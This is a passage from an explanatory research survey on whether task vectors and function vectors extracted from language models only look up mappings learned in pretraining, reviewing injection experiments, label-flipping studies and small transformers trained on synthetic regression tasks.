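# Do task vectors only look up mappings a language model already knows?

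## What are task vectors, and what does it mean to say they only look up known mappings?

A task vector is a list of a few thousand numbers that researchers copy out of a language model while it processes examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. When they put the numbers back into the same model at the right place, the model performs the task on new words without being shown examples. Two groups published versions of the method in 2023, and researchers have disagreed since about what such a vector contains. On the lookup account, the vector works like a catalogue number. It only picks out a mapping from inputs to outputs that the model learned in pretraining, the long first phase of training on a huge body of text, and the rest of the model applies that mapping. The opposing view is that the vector contains something the model computed from the examples, in which case it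 could in principle carry a mapping the model didn't learn in pretraining.

### In-context learning and the residual stream

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it gets from text to probabilities. In-context learning is a model's performing a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to those weights. A prompt for antonyms might read:

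> hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, dark →

A capable model continues with "light". The three complete pairs are the demonstrations, and "dark" is the query. Nothing in the prompt names the task. If the prompt is only "dark →" (a zero-shot prompt, with no demonstrations), the model usually gets it wrong. The arrow could just as well introduce a translation or a synonym as an opposite. *In-context Learning*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Harsha (2024), dates the modern study of the effect to 2020, when Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could reach leading benchmark scores from prompts alone.

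A model that "learns" from three pairs may work out that the output is the opposite of the input, or it may recognise a kind of list it has seen many times. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) calls these task learning and task retrieval, and describes a model in the retrieval mode as able to "predict without learning a new skill". The lookup account covers only extracted vectors, so someone could accept it and still hold that models learn new mappings from their prompts by some other route.

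When GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, processes the antonym prompt, each token has its own vector of 4,096 numbers. The vector starts out representing the token alone, and then each of the model's 28 layers adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is called the hidden state at that layer.

A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads, of which GPT-J has 16 per layer, move information between token positions: a head working at the final arrow can read from the positions of "cold", "short" and "late" and write the result into the arrow's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there. For the last token of the prompt, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the whole update as

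$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its $j$-th attention head. After the last layer the model converts the final arrow's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and "light" should come out on top.

Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can add a vector there too. Injection means adding an extracted vector to the residual stream, or replacing a hidden state with it, while the model processes a prompt without demonstrations. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) write both variants as one formula in *Steering off Course*, $h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$, where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, $v$ is the vector and $\lambda$ is its strength. Setting $\alpha = 1$ adds the scaled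 vector to the old hidden state, while $\alpha = 0$ replaces the old state with it.

### Taking the hidden state at the arrow

The simpler of the two 2023 methods comes from Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. (They took the name "task vector" from earlier work on changes to a model's weights, which is a different thing.) Their hypothesis was that a model does in-context learning in two stages. In the first, it reads the demonstrations $S$ and computes a vector $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$. In the second, it applies that vector to the query $x$. If $T$ stands for the model, the claim is

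$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$$

An ordinary run of the model does not keep the stages apart. The early layers at the final arrow have access to "dark", so $\theta$ might simply contain the answer. The later layers have access to the demonstrations, so they might not need $\theta$ at all. The procedure closes off both routes:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, for instance "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, plum →".
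2. Copy the hidden state at the final arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "dark →" alone. When layer $L$ has finished, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the task vector, let the remaining layers run, and read off the next token.

Step 3 erases any information about "dark" that the first $L$ layers had stored at the arrow's position, so the later layers have to get the query from its own position. Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by testing the layers on separate development data. They also tried blocking the model's attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but this worked poorly.

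They tested seven open models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 tasks with one-token answers, covering letter and list manipulations, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. The method kept around 80–90% of the accuracy the same models reached with demonstrations in the prompt. With neither demonstrations nor a task vector, the models reached only 10–20%. On antonyms, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 19% with neither, 74% with the task vector and 80% with the demonstrations.

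Results varied considerably around these averages. LLaMA 13B's accuracy at naming the letter before a given letter fell from 50% with demonstrations to 34% with the vector, while its accuracy at naming the letter after rose from 94% to 100%. Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model, dropped from 76% to 26% on English-to-Spanish translation. The vector had little to add on some tasks, such as picking the first item of a list, which LLaMA 13B did correctly 77% of the time with no demonstrations.

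In a second experiment, Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA demonstrations of one task and injected the vector for a different task that takes the same kind of input. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for gerunds ("go → going"), the model produced the gerund 95% of the time. When the demonstrations showed the next letter and the vector was for upper case, it produced the capital letter 77% of the time. When the demonstrations picked the last item in a list and the vector was for picking the first, it picked the first 78% of the time. They concluded that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely disregards the demonstrations.

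That seems right, because a change at one position in one layer outweighed a prompt full of contrary evidence. But the experiment covered only three pairs of familiar tasks, and the outcome would be the same whether the gerund vector merely identified the gerund task or contained instructions for forming gerunds.

Their stability check has a similar limit, because its result fits both explanations. They extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying the demonstrations and the dummy query, and found that vectors for the same task lay close together while different tasks formed separate clusters. Vectors that only identify a known mapping should cluster this way, since a vector for antonyms should not depend on which antonyms were in the prompt. But vectors that roughly average the demonstrated pairs would probably cluster too, with averages of antonym pairs closer to each other than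 to averages of country-capital pairs.

### Summing the outputs of a few attention heads

Todd and colleagues began from a similar observation. They averaged the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J as it processed a zero-shot prompt. The model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. They then looked for the components responsible, searching only attention heads because only those move information between token positions.

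The first step is to record the average output of every head over a set $P_t$ of prompts for task $t$, keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly:

$$\bar{a}^t_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The second step uses prompts with shuffled labels, such as "hot → late, tall → cold, early → short, dark →". The words are the same but the pairing no longer shows a task, and the model becomes less likely to say "light". Todd and colleagues ran the model on such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, replaced the output of a single head with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

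$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^t_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

If "light" had a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt, say, and 0.25 once the head's output was replaced, the effect would be 0.15. Averaging over shuffled prompts $\tilde{P}_t$ and over the whole set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$ gives the average indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \big[ \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) \big]$$

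where $\mathbb{E}$ is a plain average over whatever its subscript names: first the shuffled prompts of one task, then the tasks.

The heads with the highest scores form a set $\mathcal{H}$, and the function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{H}} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

For GPT-J, they used 100 intact prompts and 25 shuffled prompts per task, each with ten demonstrations, and kept ten of the 448 heads. For Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, they kept 100 heads. They then added the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way up the model (layer 9 in GPT-J).

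Two features of this method matter for the argument over lookup. Each head's score is averaged over tasks, so the same ten heads are used for every task, and the antonym vector differs from the French-translation vector only in the average outputs of those heads. Each vector is also averaged over many prompts with different demonstrations, so it can contain little that is specific to any one prompt. Whatever makes the antonym vector work must therefore be common to antonym prompts in general.

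Across six representative tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the plain average of the hidden states at the same layer raised it to only 9.5%. Function vectors also raised Llama 2 70B's zero-shot accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%, and GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 90.8%. The vectors worked in running text too. When GPT-J continued the phrase "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it produced the antonym of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

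These percentages count only the queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% is best read as the share of GPT-J's in-context ability that the vector restores. Todd and colleagues report that removing this filter changes the results little. On 34 other tasks, the vectors gave 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. On a few tasks, including synonyms and sentiment, they had almost no effect on GPT-J.

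Both methods did worse in later tests on more models. Da Silva and colleagues tried them on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 tasks, and counted how often a zero-shot prompt with the vector came within 90% of the model's accuracy with five demonstrations. Function vectors reached that level in 20% of model-task combinations with settings like the original ones, and in 52% after a search over the number of heads and the strength of the vector. Task vectors reached it in 35%. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the two methods seem to extract similar representations, but also that function vectors had not yet worked on Google's Gemma 3 models.

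If task vectors fail in a large share of cases where the model plainly knows the task, a failure on an unfamiliar mapping may reflect the extraction recipe more than a limit on what vectors can hold. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a useful standard, counting a vector as successfully formed when accuracy with it is close to accuracy with the demonstrations and higher than zero-shot accuracy. A failure on an unfamiliar mapping is informative when the same recipe in the same model meets that standard on familiar tasks.

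A third method is also common. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) averages the last token's hidden state over 15 prompts with demonstrations, subtracts the average over 15 prompts without them, and adds the difference to new prompts. Nadaf calls this difference a function vector, although the method does not select attention heads. "Extracted vector" is a convenient name for all three kinds of vector.

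### What the lookup account claims

The lookup account does not come from any single paper. In the early work, Todd and colleagues come closest to stating it when they write that a function vector "does not directly perform a task" but "triggers the execution of a specific procedure". They compare it to a function reference in a computer program, a short piece of data that lets one part of the program call code written elsewhere and is useless without that code.

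Their argument for the first half of the remark uses antonyms. Suppose adding a fixed vector $v$ to any word's representation were enough to give the representation of its opposite. Then dark + $v$ = light, and since the relation holds in both directions, light + $v$ = dark. Together these give dark + 2$v$ = dark, so $v$ would be zero and "dark" and "light" would have the same representation. Addition alone therefore can't produce antonyms, but injecting a fixed vector into the model does, so the model's later layers must perform some nonlinear computation to produce them.

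This leaves open where that computation gets its content. The lookup account adds that all of the content was in the weights before anyone wrote the prompt, and that the vector only selects it. Todd and colleagues did not test this. They chose their heads using only tasks on which the model's in-context accuracy beat a simple baseline, and the tasks were things like capitals, plurals and translations, which are common in pretraining text. Nadaf comes closer to asserting the full account, concluding from steering results on 12 tasks that the vectors "redirect existing capabilities rather than teaching new ones".

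The claim that task vectors only look up known mappings has a strong and a weak form, which differ over what the weights store. In the strong form, the weights store tables of input-output pairs. The antonym vector selects the table containing dark–light, hot–cold and thousands of other pairs, and the later layers retrieve the entry for the query. In the weak form, the weights may instead store a general procedure, such as one for capitalising any string of letters or finding the last item of any list. The two forms imply different results on inputs that pretraining never covered. For example, a procedure for capitalising would work on "blorvit", even though a table of capitalised words would have no entry for it. Evidence that a vector works on such inputs would therefore refute the strong form but not the weak form.

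The weak form is easier to defend, but it risks being too easy to defend, because any success with a vector could be attributed to some stored procedure. If that procedure could be as general as "read the pairing in this vector and apply it to the query", the weak form would include what it was meant to exclude. It makes a substantive claim only if the stored procedures are specific, such as forming an antonym or a plural, and the vector only selects among them.

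As Hendel and colleagues frame it, a task vector could define a new function rather than just select a stored one. They borrow from statistical learning theory, where a learning algorithm searches for the parameters of a function that fits the data. In their example of a linear classifier, $h(x; \theta) = \theta \cdot x$, the numbers in $\theta$ define the classifier, so changing them can produce one that was never stored. They describe in-context learning as compressing the demonstrations into such a vector. But the equation $T([S,x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$ also holds if $\theta$ is an index into a fixed list of functions in $f$, so their results do not favour either reading.

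Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific rival account in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They conjecture that an injected vector acts as a single demonstration blended from the originals. For the antonym prompt, the vector would contain a weighted mixture of "hot", "tall" and "early" as the input and a mixture of "cold", "short" and "late", with the same weights, as the output. Injecting it would turn "dark →" into a prompt with one blended example. They derive this behaviour mathematically for simplified transformers trained on linear regression. On this view, the vector carries content from the prompt. This only partly conflicts with lookup, because a model might use the blended example, like any single example, to recognise a task it already knows.

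It is also unclear what any injection experiment can establish. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared function vectors with the hidden states the model produces by itself. In two cases where injection worked well, past tenses in a Qwen model and Spanish translation in a Llama model, the effective vectors were respectively 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the hidden states on an intact prompt and on a shuffled one. Scaled down to the size of that difference, the vectors did almost nothing. Replacing the hidden state with the one from the intact prompt at the injection layer alone gave less than 2% of the gain from replacing it at that layer and every later one.

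So injecting a vector can work even if the model doesn't ordinarily perform the task that way. Two hand-picked cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and Hendel and colleagues got good results by inserting hidden states at their natural size. Their prompts contained no demonstrations, whereas those of Shih and colleagues contained shuffled ones that the later layers could still use. Still, this possibility is a reason to treat each injection result first as evidence of what the later layers can do with a given vector, and to be more careful about drawing conclusions from it about in-context learning.

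### How much would a vector have to hold?

Selecting a mapping and specifying one differ in how many bits they take, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If pretraining left a model with 1,000 stored tasks, picking out the antonym task would take log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. With a million stored tasks, it would take about 20.

Now suppose the prompt pairs each of the 26 letters with another letter at random, using each output once. There are 26! such pairings, roughly 4 × 10²⁶, so specifying one takes log₂ 26!, or about 88 bits. A random pairing follows no rule, so the prompt has to supply those bits. Ten demonstrations with ten different letters supply about 44 of them and leave the outputs for the other 16 letters undetermined. By contrast, three antonym pairs may well be enough to identify one familiar task among a thousand.

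Capacity doesn't settle the question, because a vector has room for the 88 bits as well as the 10. The hidden states in the models that Hendel and colleagues studied have between 2,560 and 6,656 numbers. Even if only the sign of each number mattered, the smallest of them would have room for 2,560 bits, about 29 times what the random alphabet requires.

The later layers have fixed weights, so they can use only information in a form they learned to read during pretraining. To use a vector that identifies a known mapping, they need to behave differently for each of a limited number of directions in the residual stream. Training on text full of recurring tasks encourages this. To use a vector that encodes an arbitrary pairing of letters, they would need a more general mechanism that takes any pairing stored in the arrow's hidden state, together with any letter, and returns that letter's partner.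 Ordinary prompts create little need for such a mechanism, because attention heads can copy the partner from the demonstrations.

A vector might therefore contain the pairs without the model being able to act on them. A separate classifier trained on the vector might recover "c goes with q" even if injecting the vector doesn't make the model map c to q. This result would not refute the lookup account, which concerns what the vector makes the model do.

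### Predictions that separate the account from its rivals

The account makes several predictions that experiments can check, though some discriminate much better than others.

- A vector should fail on mappings that the model did not acquire in pretraining. The cleanest case is a prompt-only mapping, an arbitrary pairing such as letters with random numbers that only the demonstrations specify. The account predicts that a vector from such a prompt will not work after injection, even where the model answers correctly with the demonstrations in view. If the vector carried the rule or the pairs themselves, it should work. The blended demonstration of Dong and colleagues leads to a different pattern, in which some thoroughly familiar mappings fail too, namely those that join a mapping and its inverse.
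- Success should depend on prior competence. Across tasks and across models, vectors should work where the model could already do the task and fail where it could not. Nadaf reports a correlation of this kind, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that handles a task badly will probably yield a poor vector on any theory of what vectors contain.
- The vector should need later layers to act on it. If it only selects a procedure, then injecting it after the procedure would have run should achieve nothing, and Todd and colleagues did find that the effect falls to near zero in late layers. This counts against the idea that the vector directly pushes up the probability of certain answer words. It does not count against a learned rule or a blended demonstration, which would need later layers just as much.
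- Combining vectors should not create functions that the model lacks. Adding two catalogue numbers does not in general give the number of a third book, still less of a book the library does not own. If sums of vectors reliably produced working vectors for tasks that the model had never acquired, the account would be in trouble in both its forms. Todd and colleagues had partial success in building list tasks out of simpler ones, but every composed task they report was one that the model could already perform, at least some of the time, from ten demonstrations.

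## Do examples in a prompt teach a mapping or identify a known one?

Before anyone extracted a task vector, researchers disagreed about whether a model learns a new mapping from demonstrations or only uses them to identify a task it already knows from pretraining. The lookup account applies the second idea, the retrieval view, to a single vector. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on whole models, in which researchers altered the demonstrations and recorded how the answers changed.

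### Inferring the task from the demonstrations

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the retrieval view a mathematical form. They start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one kind of content. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and they call this hidden variable a concept. Now take a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". No real biography jumps between people like this, but every line fits the biography concept, so a model that infers the concept can answer "Polish". In symbols,

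$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

For a finite list of tasks, the integral is a sum. The model weights the prediction that would be right under each task by how probable that task is given the prompt, then adds the results.

By Bayes' rule, a task's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the demonstrations under that task. Suppose a model's prior probabilities are 99% for synonyms and 1% for antonyms, and a pair like "hot → cold" is 100 times as probable in a list of antonyms as in a list of synonyms. One demonstration makes the two tasks about equally likely, and three make antonyms about 10,000 times as likely as synonyms. Xie and colleagues prove more generally that if the tasks differ enough to outweigh the confusion caused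 by the unnatural jumps between demonstrations, the weight of every wrong task shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate.

A task outside the prior has a prior probability of zero, and no number of demonstrations can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The model will instead use the known tasks that best fit the demonstrations. The proof does not cover this case, since it assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those in pretraining, but Xie and colleagues tested it on a small scale. They trained a four-layer transformer on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. It learned in context from prompts built on those five concepts but failed on prompts built on five new ones.

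A model trained on only five concepts, though, has little reason to learn anything more general. What the formula rules out depends on what the prior contains. If a model gave every possible pairing of the 26 letters a small prior probability, Bayesian updating would let it learn a random pairing from the prompt, and the demonstrations would supply all 88 bits. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that even a model's adaptation to reversed or meaningless labels is consistent with Bayesian learning. So Bayesian inference alone does not imply lookup. The retrieval view must also assume that the prior covers only a limited set of tasks from pretraining.

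### Changing the labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two possibilities their usual names. Task recognition is using the demonstrations to identify a task already known from pretraining, and task learning is using them to acquire a mapping not known before. They define recognition by what it can ignore. If a model only recognises the task, then

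$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

where the $x_i$ are the demonstration inputs, the $y_i$ are their labels and $x_{\text{test}}$ is the query. The model needs to see what the inputs look like and what the labels look like, but which label goes with which input makes no difference.

This suggests experiments that change only the labels. For a task of judging whether film reviews are favourable, the two abilities predict different scores:

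| Labels | Good review | Bad review | Score from recognition alone | Score from following the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (correct) | positive | negative | high | high |
| Random | coin toss | coin toss | high | near 50% |
| Abstract | foo | bar | near 50% | high |
| Flipped, scored against the true labels | negative | positive | high | near 0% |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, testing six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Prompts normally contained 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered scores by only 0–5 points in nearly every model, averaging 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. With two of the models, they also tried making every label wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at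 least 92% of the benefit of demonstrations. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, the score fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above the score with no demonstrations.

Other changes to the demonstrations hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3–16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5–16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. With either the inputs or the labels removed, the models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. The models seemed to get the kind of text, the set of possible answers and the format from the demonstrations, and the mapping from pretraining. Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means picking up the pairing of inputs with labels, models "do not learn new tasks at test time". They acknowledged that adapting to the format and the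 range of answers is learning in a broader sense.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The benchmarks all had meaningful answers, so a model that recognised the task didn't need the pairs. The experiment shows that models can do without the pairs, but not that they can't use them. The averages also hide some large drops, including one of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial news sentences. The result doesn't carry over to the open-ended tasks used to study function vectors, where GPT-J lost well over half of its accuracy when Todd and colleagues shuffled the outputs in their prompts.

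### Abstract and flipped labels

Abstract labels test more directly whether examples teach a mapping, because a model can't produce them just by recognizing a mapping it already knows. Pan and colleagues tested gold, random and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They used numbers, letters or symbols as abstract labels and assigned them afresh for each prompt, so that a model could not benefit from already associating, say, "0" with "negative".

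With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat as models grew and saw more demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model already beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models did poorly and extra demonstrations didn't help them, but large models improved steadily. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well as they did with gold labels. LLaMA 65B also improved but still scored lower than it did with gold labels. Scores rose more steeply for sentiment than for natural language inference, the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

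Pan and colleagues interpret this as two separate abilities, task recognition and task learning, of which only task learning grows with scale. The evidence that task learning grows is stronger than the evidence that recognition does not. The rise in scores with abstract labels is hard to explain unless the models used the pairs. The flat score with random pairs is harder to interpret, because random pairs will lower the score of a large model that uses them, which could hide an improvement in recognition.

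Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found a similar pattern with flipped labels, using 16 demonstrations per class. As they flipped more of the labels, small models changed their answers little. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped. It would have fallen to 9.7% if it had followed the flipped labels perfectly, so it mostly followed them. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, so the flipped labels cancelled the effect of their prior knowledge without teaching them the flipped mapping.

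Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models better with "foo" and "bar" but less likely to follow flipped labels. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% under full flipping, while the tuned versions never went clearly below chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports a lasting effect of pretraining. Models that could do a task at all usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with the normal ones.

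All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not describe newer ones. If the trend with size has continued, larger models since then should follow unfamiliar labels more readily, but the effect of instruction tuning makes this uncertain for flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) repeats the flipped-label test on small models. Their predictions matched the flipped labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is close to guessing and similar to the older GPT-3 result. The paper also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this is uninformative because the rate counts only predictions that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible when every label is flipped.

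### Does success with abstract labels show task learning?

The case against the retrieval view is now fairly strong. Pan and colleagues assigned labels at random for each prompt, so the models could not have learned in pretraining which number or letter stood for a good review. The models still produced the right labels, and large ones improved with more demonstrations. Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex models on an unfamiliar task. They gave the models lists of 16 whole numbers that fell on either side of a hidden threshold, and asked which side a new list fell on. The rule's coefficients were chosen at random, so a model could only have learned it from the demonstrations. The largest model beat chance by 19 percentage points, and no smaller model beat chance by more than 9.

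But the prompt has to supply little information in the film-review case. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad only needs to learn which of two visible labels goes with which group, which is one bit. Even with six classes, there are only 720 ways to assign six labels, or about 9.5 bits. Nearly all of the difficulty is in sorting the reviews, which the model could already do before it saw the prompt. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels and also scrambled the words of the reviews and other inputs, even the largest models fell to chance on almost every dataset. This shows that the success with "foo" and "bar" depended on understanding the inputs. It doesn't show that the models are unable to learn, since, as Wei and colleagues point out, a person would struggle too.

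Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this reply in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* They suggest that a model handles abstract labels by finding an earlier example similar to the query and copying its label, and that it could have learned both steps in training. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on artificial sequences in which a linear function sorted the inputs into groups and an offset determined each group's label. The offset was fixed within each sequence but differed between sequences. Some models were trained on a narrow range of offsets and others on a wide one. Only the model trained on the widest range, from 100 to 2,000, handled labels from offsets of 3,000 and above, which were not in any model's training data.

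They then replaced the linear function with a quadratic one. The correct label was still likely to be somewhere in the prompt, but now even the widely trained model failed. The model could learn to copy unfamiliar labels through practice, but copying helped only if the model could also judge correctly which examples were similar. Xie and colleagues had anticipated something like this when they suggested that a model might handle unseen concepts by combining known content with general operations such as copying.

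The experiment shows how success with abstract labels could arise without much task learning. It doesn't show that large language models succeed this way, although their pretraining text surely gives them many chances to learn copying. It also doesn't easily explain the Codex result. A model might classify a list of numbers by copying the label of the nearest example, but the relevant similarity in that task depends on coefficients the model has never seen.

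Wang and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3 8B. They took 1,000 words from the model's vocabulary and sorted them into ten classes with a random linear rule applied to 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent each word. Llama's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did far better when they repeated the same ten word-label pairs, so that it only had to copy. A GPT-2 model trained on a smaller version of the classification task could do it, so they infer that Llama failed because the task was unfamiliar.

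The failure is weak evidence about mappings with a more natural structure, because the rule has 300 random coefficients and doesn't correspond to anything a reader would notice about the words. The copying result matters just as much for the lookup account. Llama had no stored link between those words and those labels, yet it produced the right labels while the pairs were in the prompt.

### Is fitting a function a kind of selection?

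Wang and colleagues claim more broadly that in-context learning stays within the kinds of function a model was trained on. They trained three GPT-2 models, each on a single class of function with 20 numbers as input. The classes were linear functions, $y = w \cdot x$, quadratic functions, $y = w \cdot x^2$, with each input number squared, and small neural networks. Each sequence used a new function from the class, so the model had to work out the coefficients $w$ from the demonstrations.

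Each model reached near-zero error on new functions from the class it was trained on. On functions from another class, its error approached that of an ordinary model from its training class, fitted to the same demonstrations by gradient descent. So the model trained on linear functions fitted a linear function to quadratic data. This did not help it predict the outputs, because the inputs are symmetric around zero and the best linear fit is zero everywhere. Its error also rose sharply at exactly 20 demonstrations, as linear regression's error is known to do when there are as many examples as coefficients. Training on up to a million different linear functions did not help it with quadratic ones.

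A fourth model, trained on all three classes, performed about as well on unfamiliar functions as the best of the three specialists, which was always the one trained on neural networks. Wang and colleagues call this algorithm selection, meaning that the model picks the class from its training that best fits the demonstrations. They also offer a proof, but it assumes that the matrix $xx^\top$ for a single example has no eigenvalue below 1, which is impossible when $x$ has more than one dimension, so the experiments are better evidence. They saw the same behaviour in a pretrained language model. Its prompts contained sentences that it could sort by sentiment, subject or location, labelled with meaningless strings. As the prompt grew longer, the model increasingly used the criterion behind the demonstrations.

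Whether this supports the retrieval view depends on whether tuning a function within a class counts as selecting it. Wang and colleagues separate the two steps themselves when they write the prediction as

$$p(y \mid x_{1:T}) = p(y \mid x_{1:T}, \phi)\; p(\phi \mid x_{1:T-1})$$

where $\phi$ is the inferred task and $x_{1:T}$ is the prompt up to and including the query. The second factor chooses a class from those seen in training. The first uses the demonstrations to refine the prediction within it.

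Choosing among three classes takes about 1.6 bits. Specifying the 20 coefficients of a linear function takes 80 bits even at a coarse 4 bits each, nearly as many as the random alphabet. Almost all of the information about the function therefore comes from the prompt. The model had never seen that function, yet it could then compute it for new inputs. This is task learning as Pan and colleagues define it. It's misleading to call it selection because the model had practised fitting functions of that kind, since it still had to get the coefficients from the prompt.

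For these small models, the results refute the view that every mapping was stored in advance and is only retrieved. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that training fixes which families of mapping a model can learn from a prompt. Wang and colleagues make this narrower claim when they explain that they do not deny generalisation to new instances of a task.

The narrower claim is hard to test on a large language model, because nobody has a list of the task families it was trained on. If a model succeeds on a strange task, someone can always reply that the training data contained something similar. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle abstract labels by mapping them back to concepts from pretraining, which could count as an advanced form of task recognition. A more useful question is how much of a particular mapping the prompt had to supply. By that measure, handling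 flipped sentiment labels is close to pure retrieval, while fitting a linear function is mostly learning.

### From the whole model to one vector

Prompting experiments measure how a whole model behaves when the demonstrations are in the prompt. The lookup account is about what a single task vector does without the demonstrations, so results from prompting experiments don't necessarily apply to task vectors.

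A prompt might label good reviews "foo" and bad ones "bar". Attention heads at the final arrow can then attend to a similar review earlier in the prompt and copy its label. Before that step, the arrow's hidden state might hold only something like "judge the sentiment, then copy the label". If a researcher injects that state into a prompt with a single new review and no demonstrations, the vector fails because the later layers have no label to copy, even though the model had learned the labels from the original prompt. To succeed, the vector would have to carry both labels and the sentiment each one stands for, in a form that the later layers can use.

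If a model can't follow a mapping when given demonstrations, there is little reason to expect a working task vector from that prompt, and the failure isn't evidence about what task vectors can hold. An informative test needs a mapping that the model follows from demonstrations but could not have learned in pretraining. The second condition is hard to verify for a model trained on much of the internet, but much easier for a small transformer whose entire training data the researchers wrote themselves.

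## Do small transformers trained from scratch form vectors that index memorised tasks?

"Already known" has an exact meaning for a small transformer trained on artificial data, because the experimenters choose every training task. A task is known if it is on their list and unknown if it is newly drawn from the distribution that produced the list. If the tasks are simple enough, the experimenters can also calculate the best possible predictions when the task must be on the list and when it can be any task from the distribution. They can then check which predictions the trained model's output is closer to.

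### Memorising a list or learning the whole family

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made this comparison for linear functions of eight numbers, $y = w \cdot x$ plus some noise. They drew a fixed number $M$ of weight vectors, trained a transformer on prompts of up to 16 examples from those functions only, and tested it on new ones. A model that knows only the list does best by averaging the stored weights:

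$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p(w_i \mid \text{examples})\; w_i$$

This is the Bayesian formula from the retrieval view, applied to a finite list of tasks. A model that must handle any linear function does best with ridge regression, a standard method that fits the weights to the examples while pulling them slightly towards zero.

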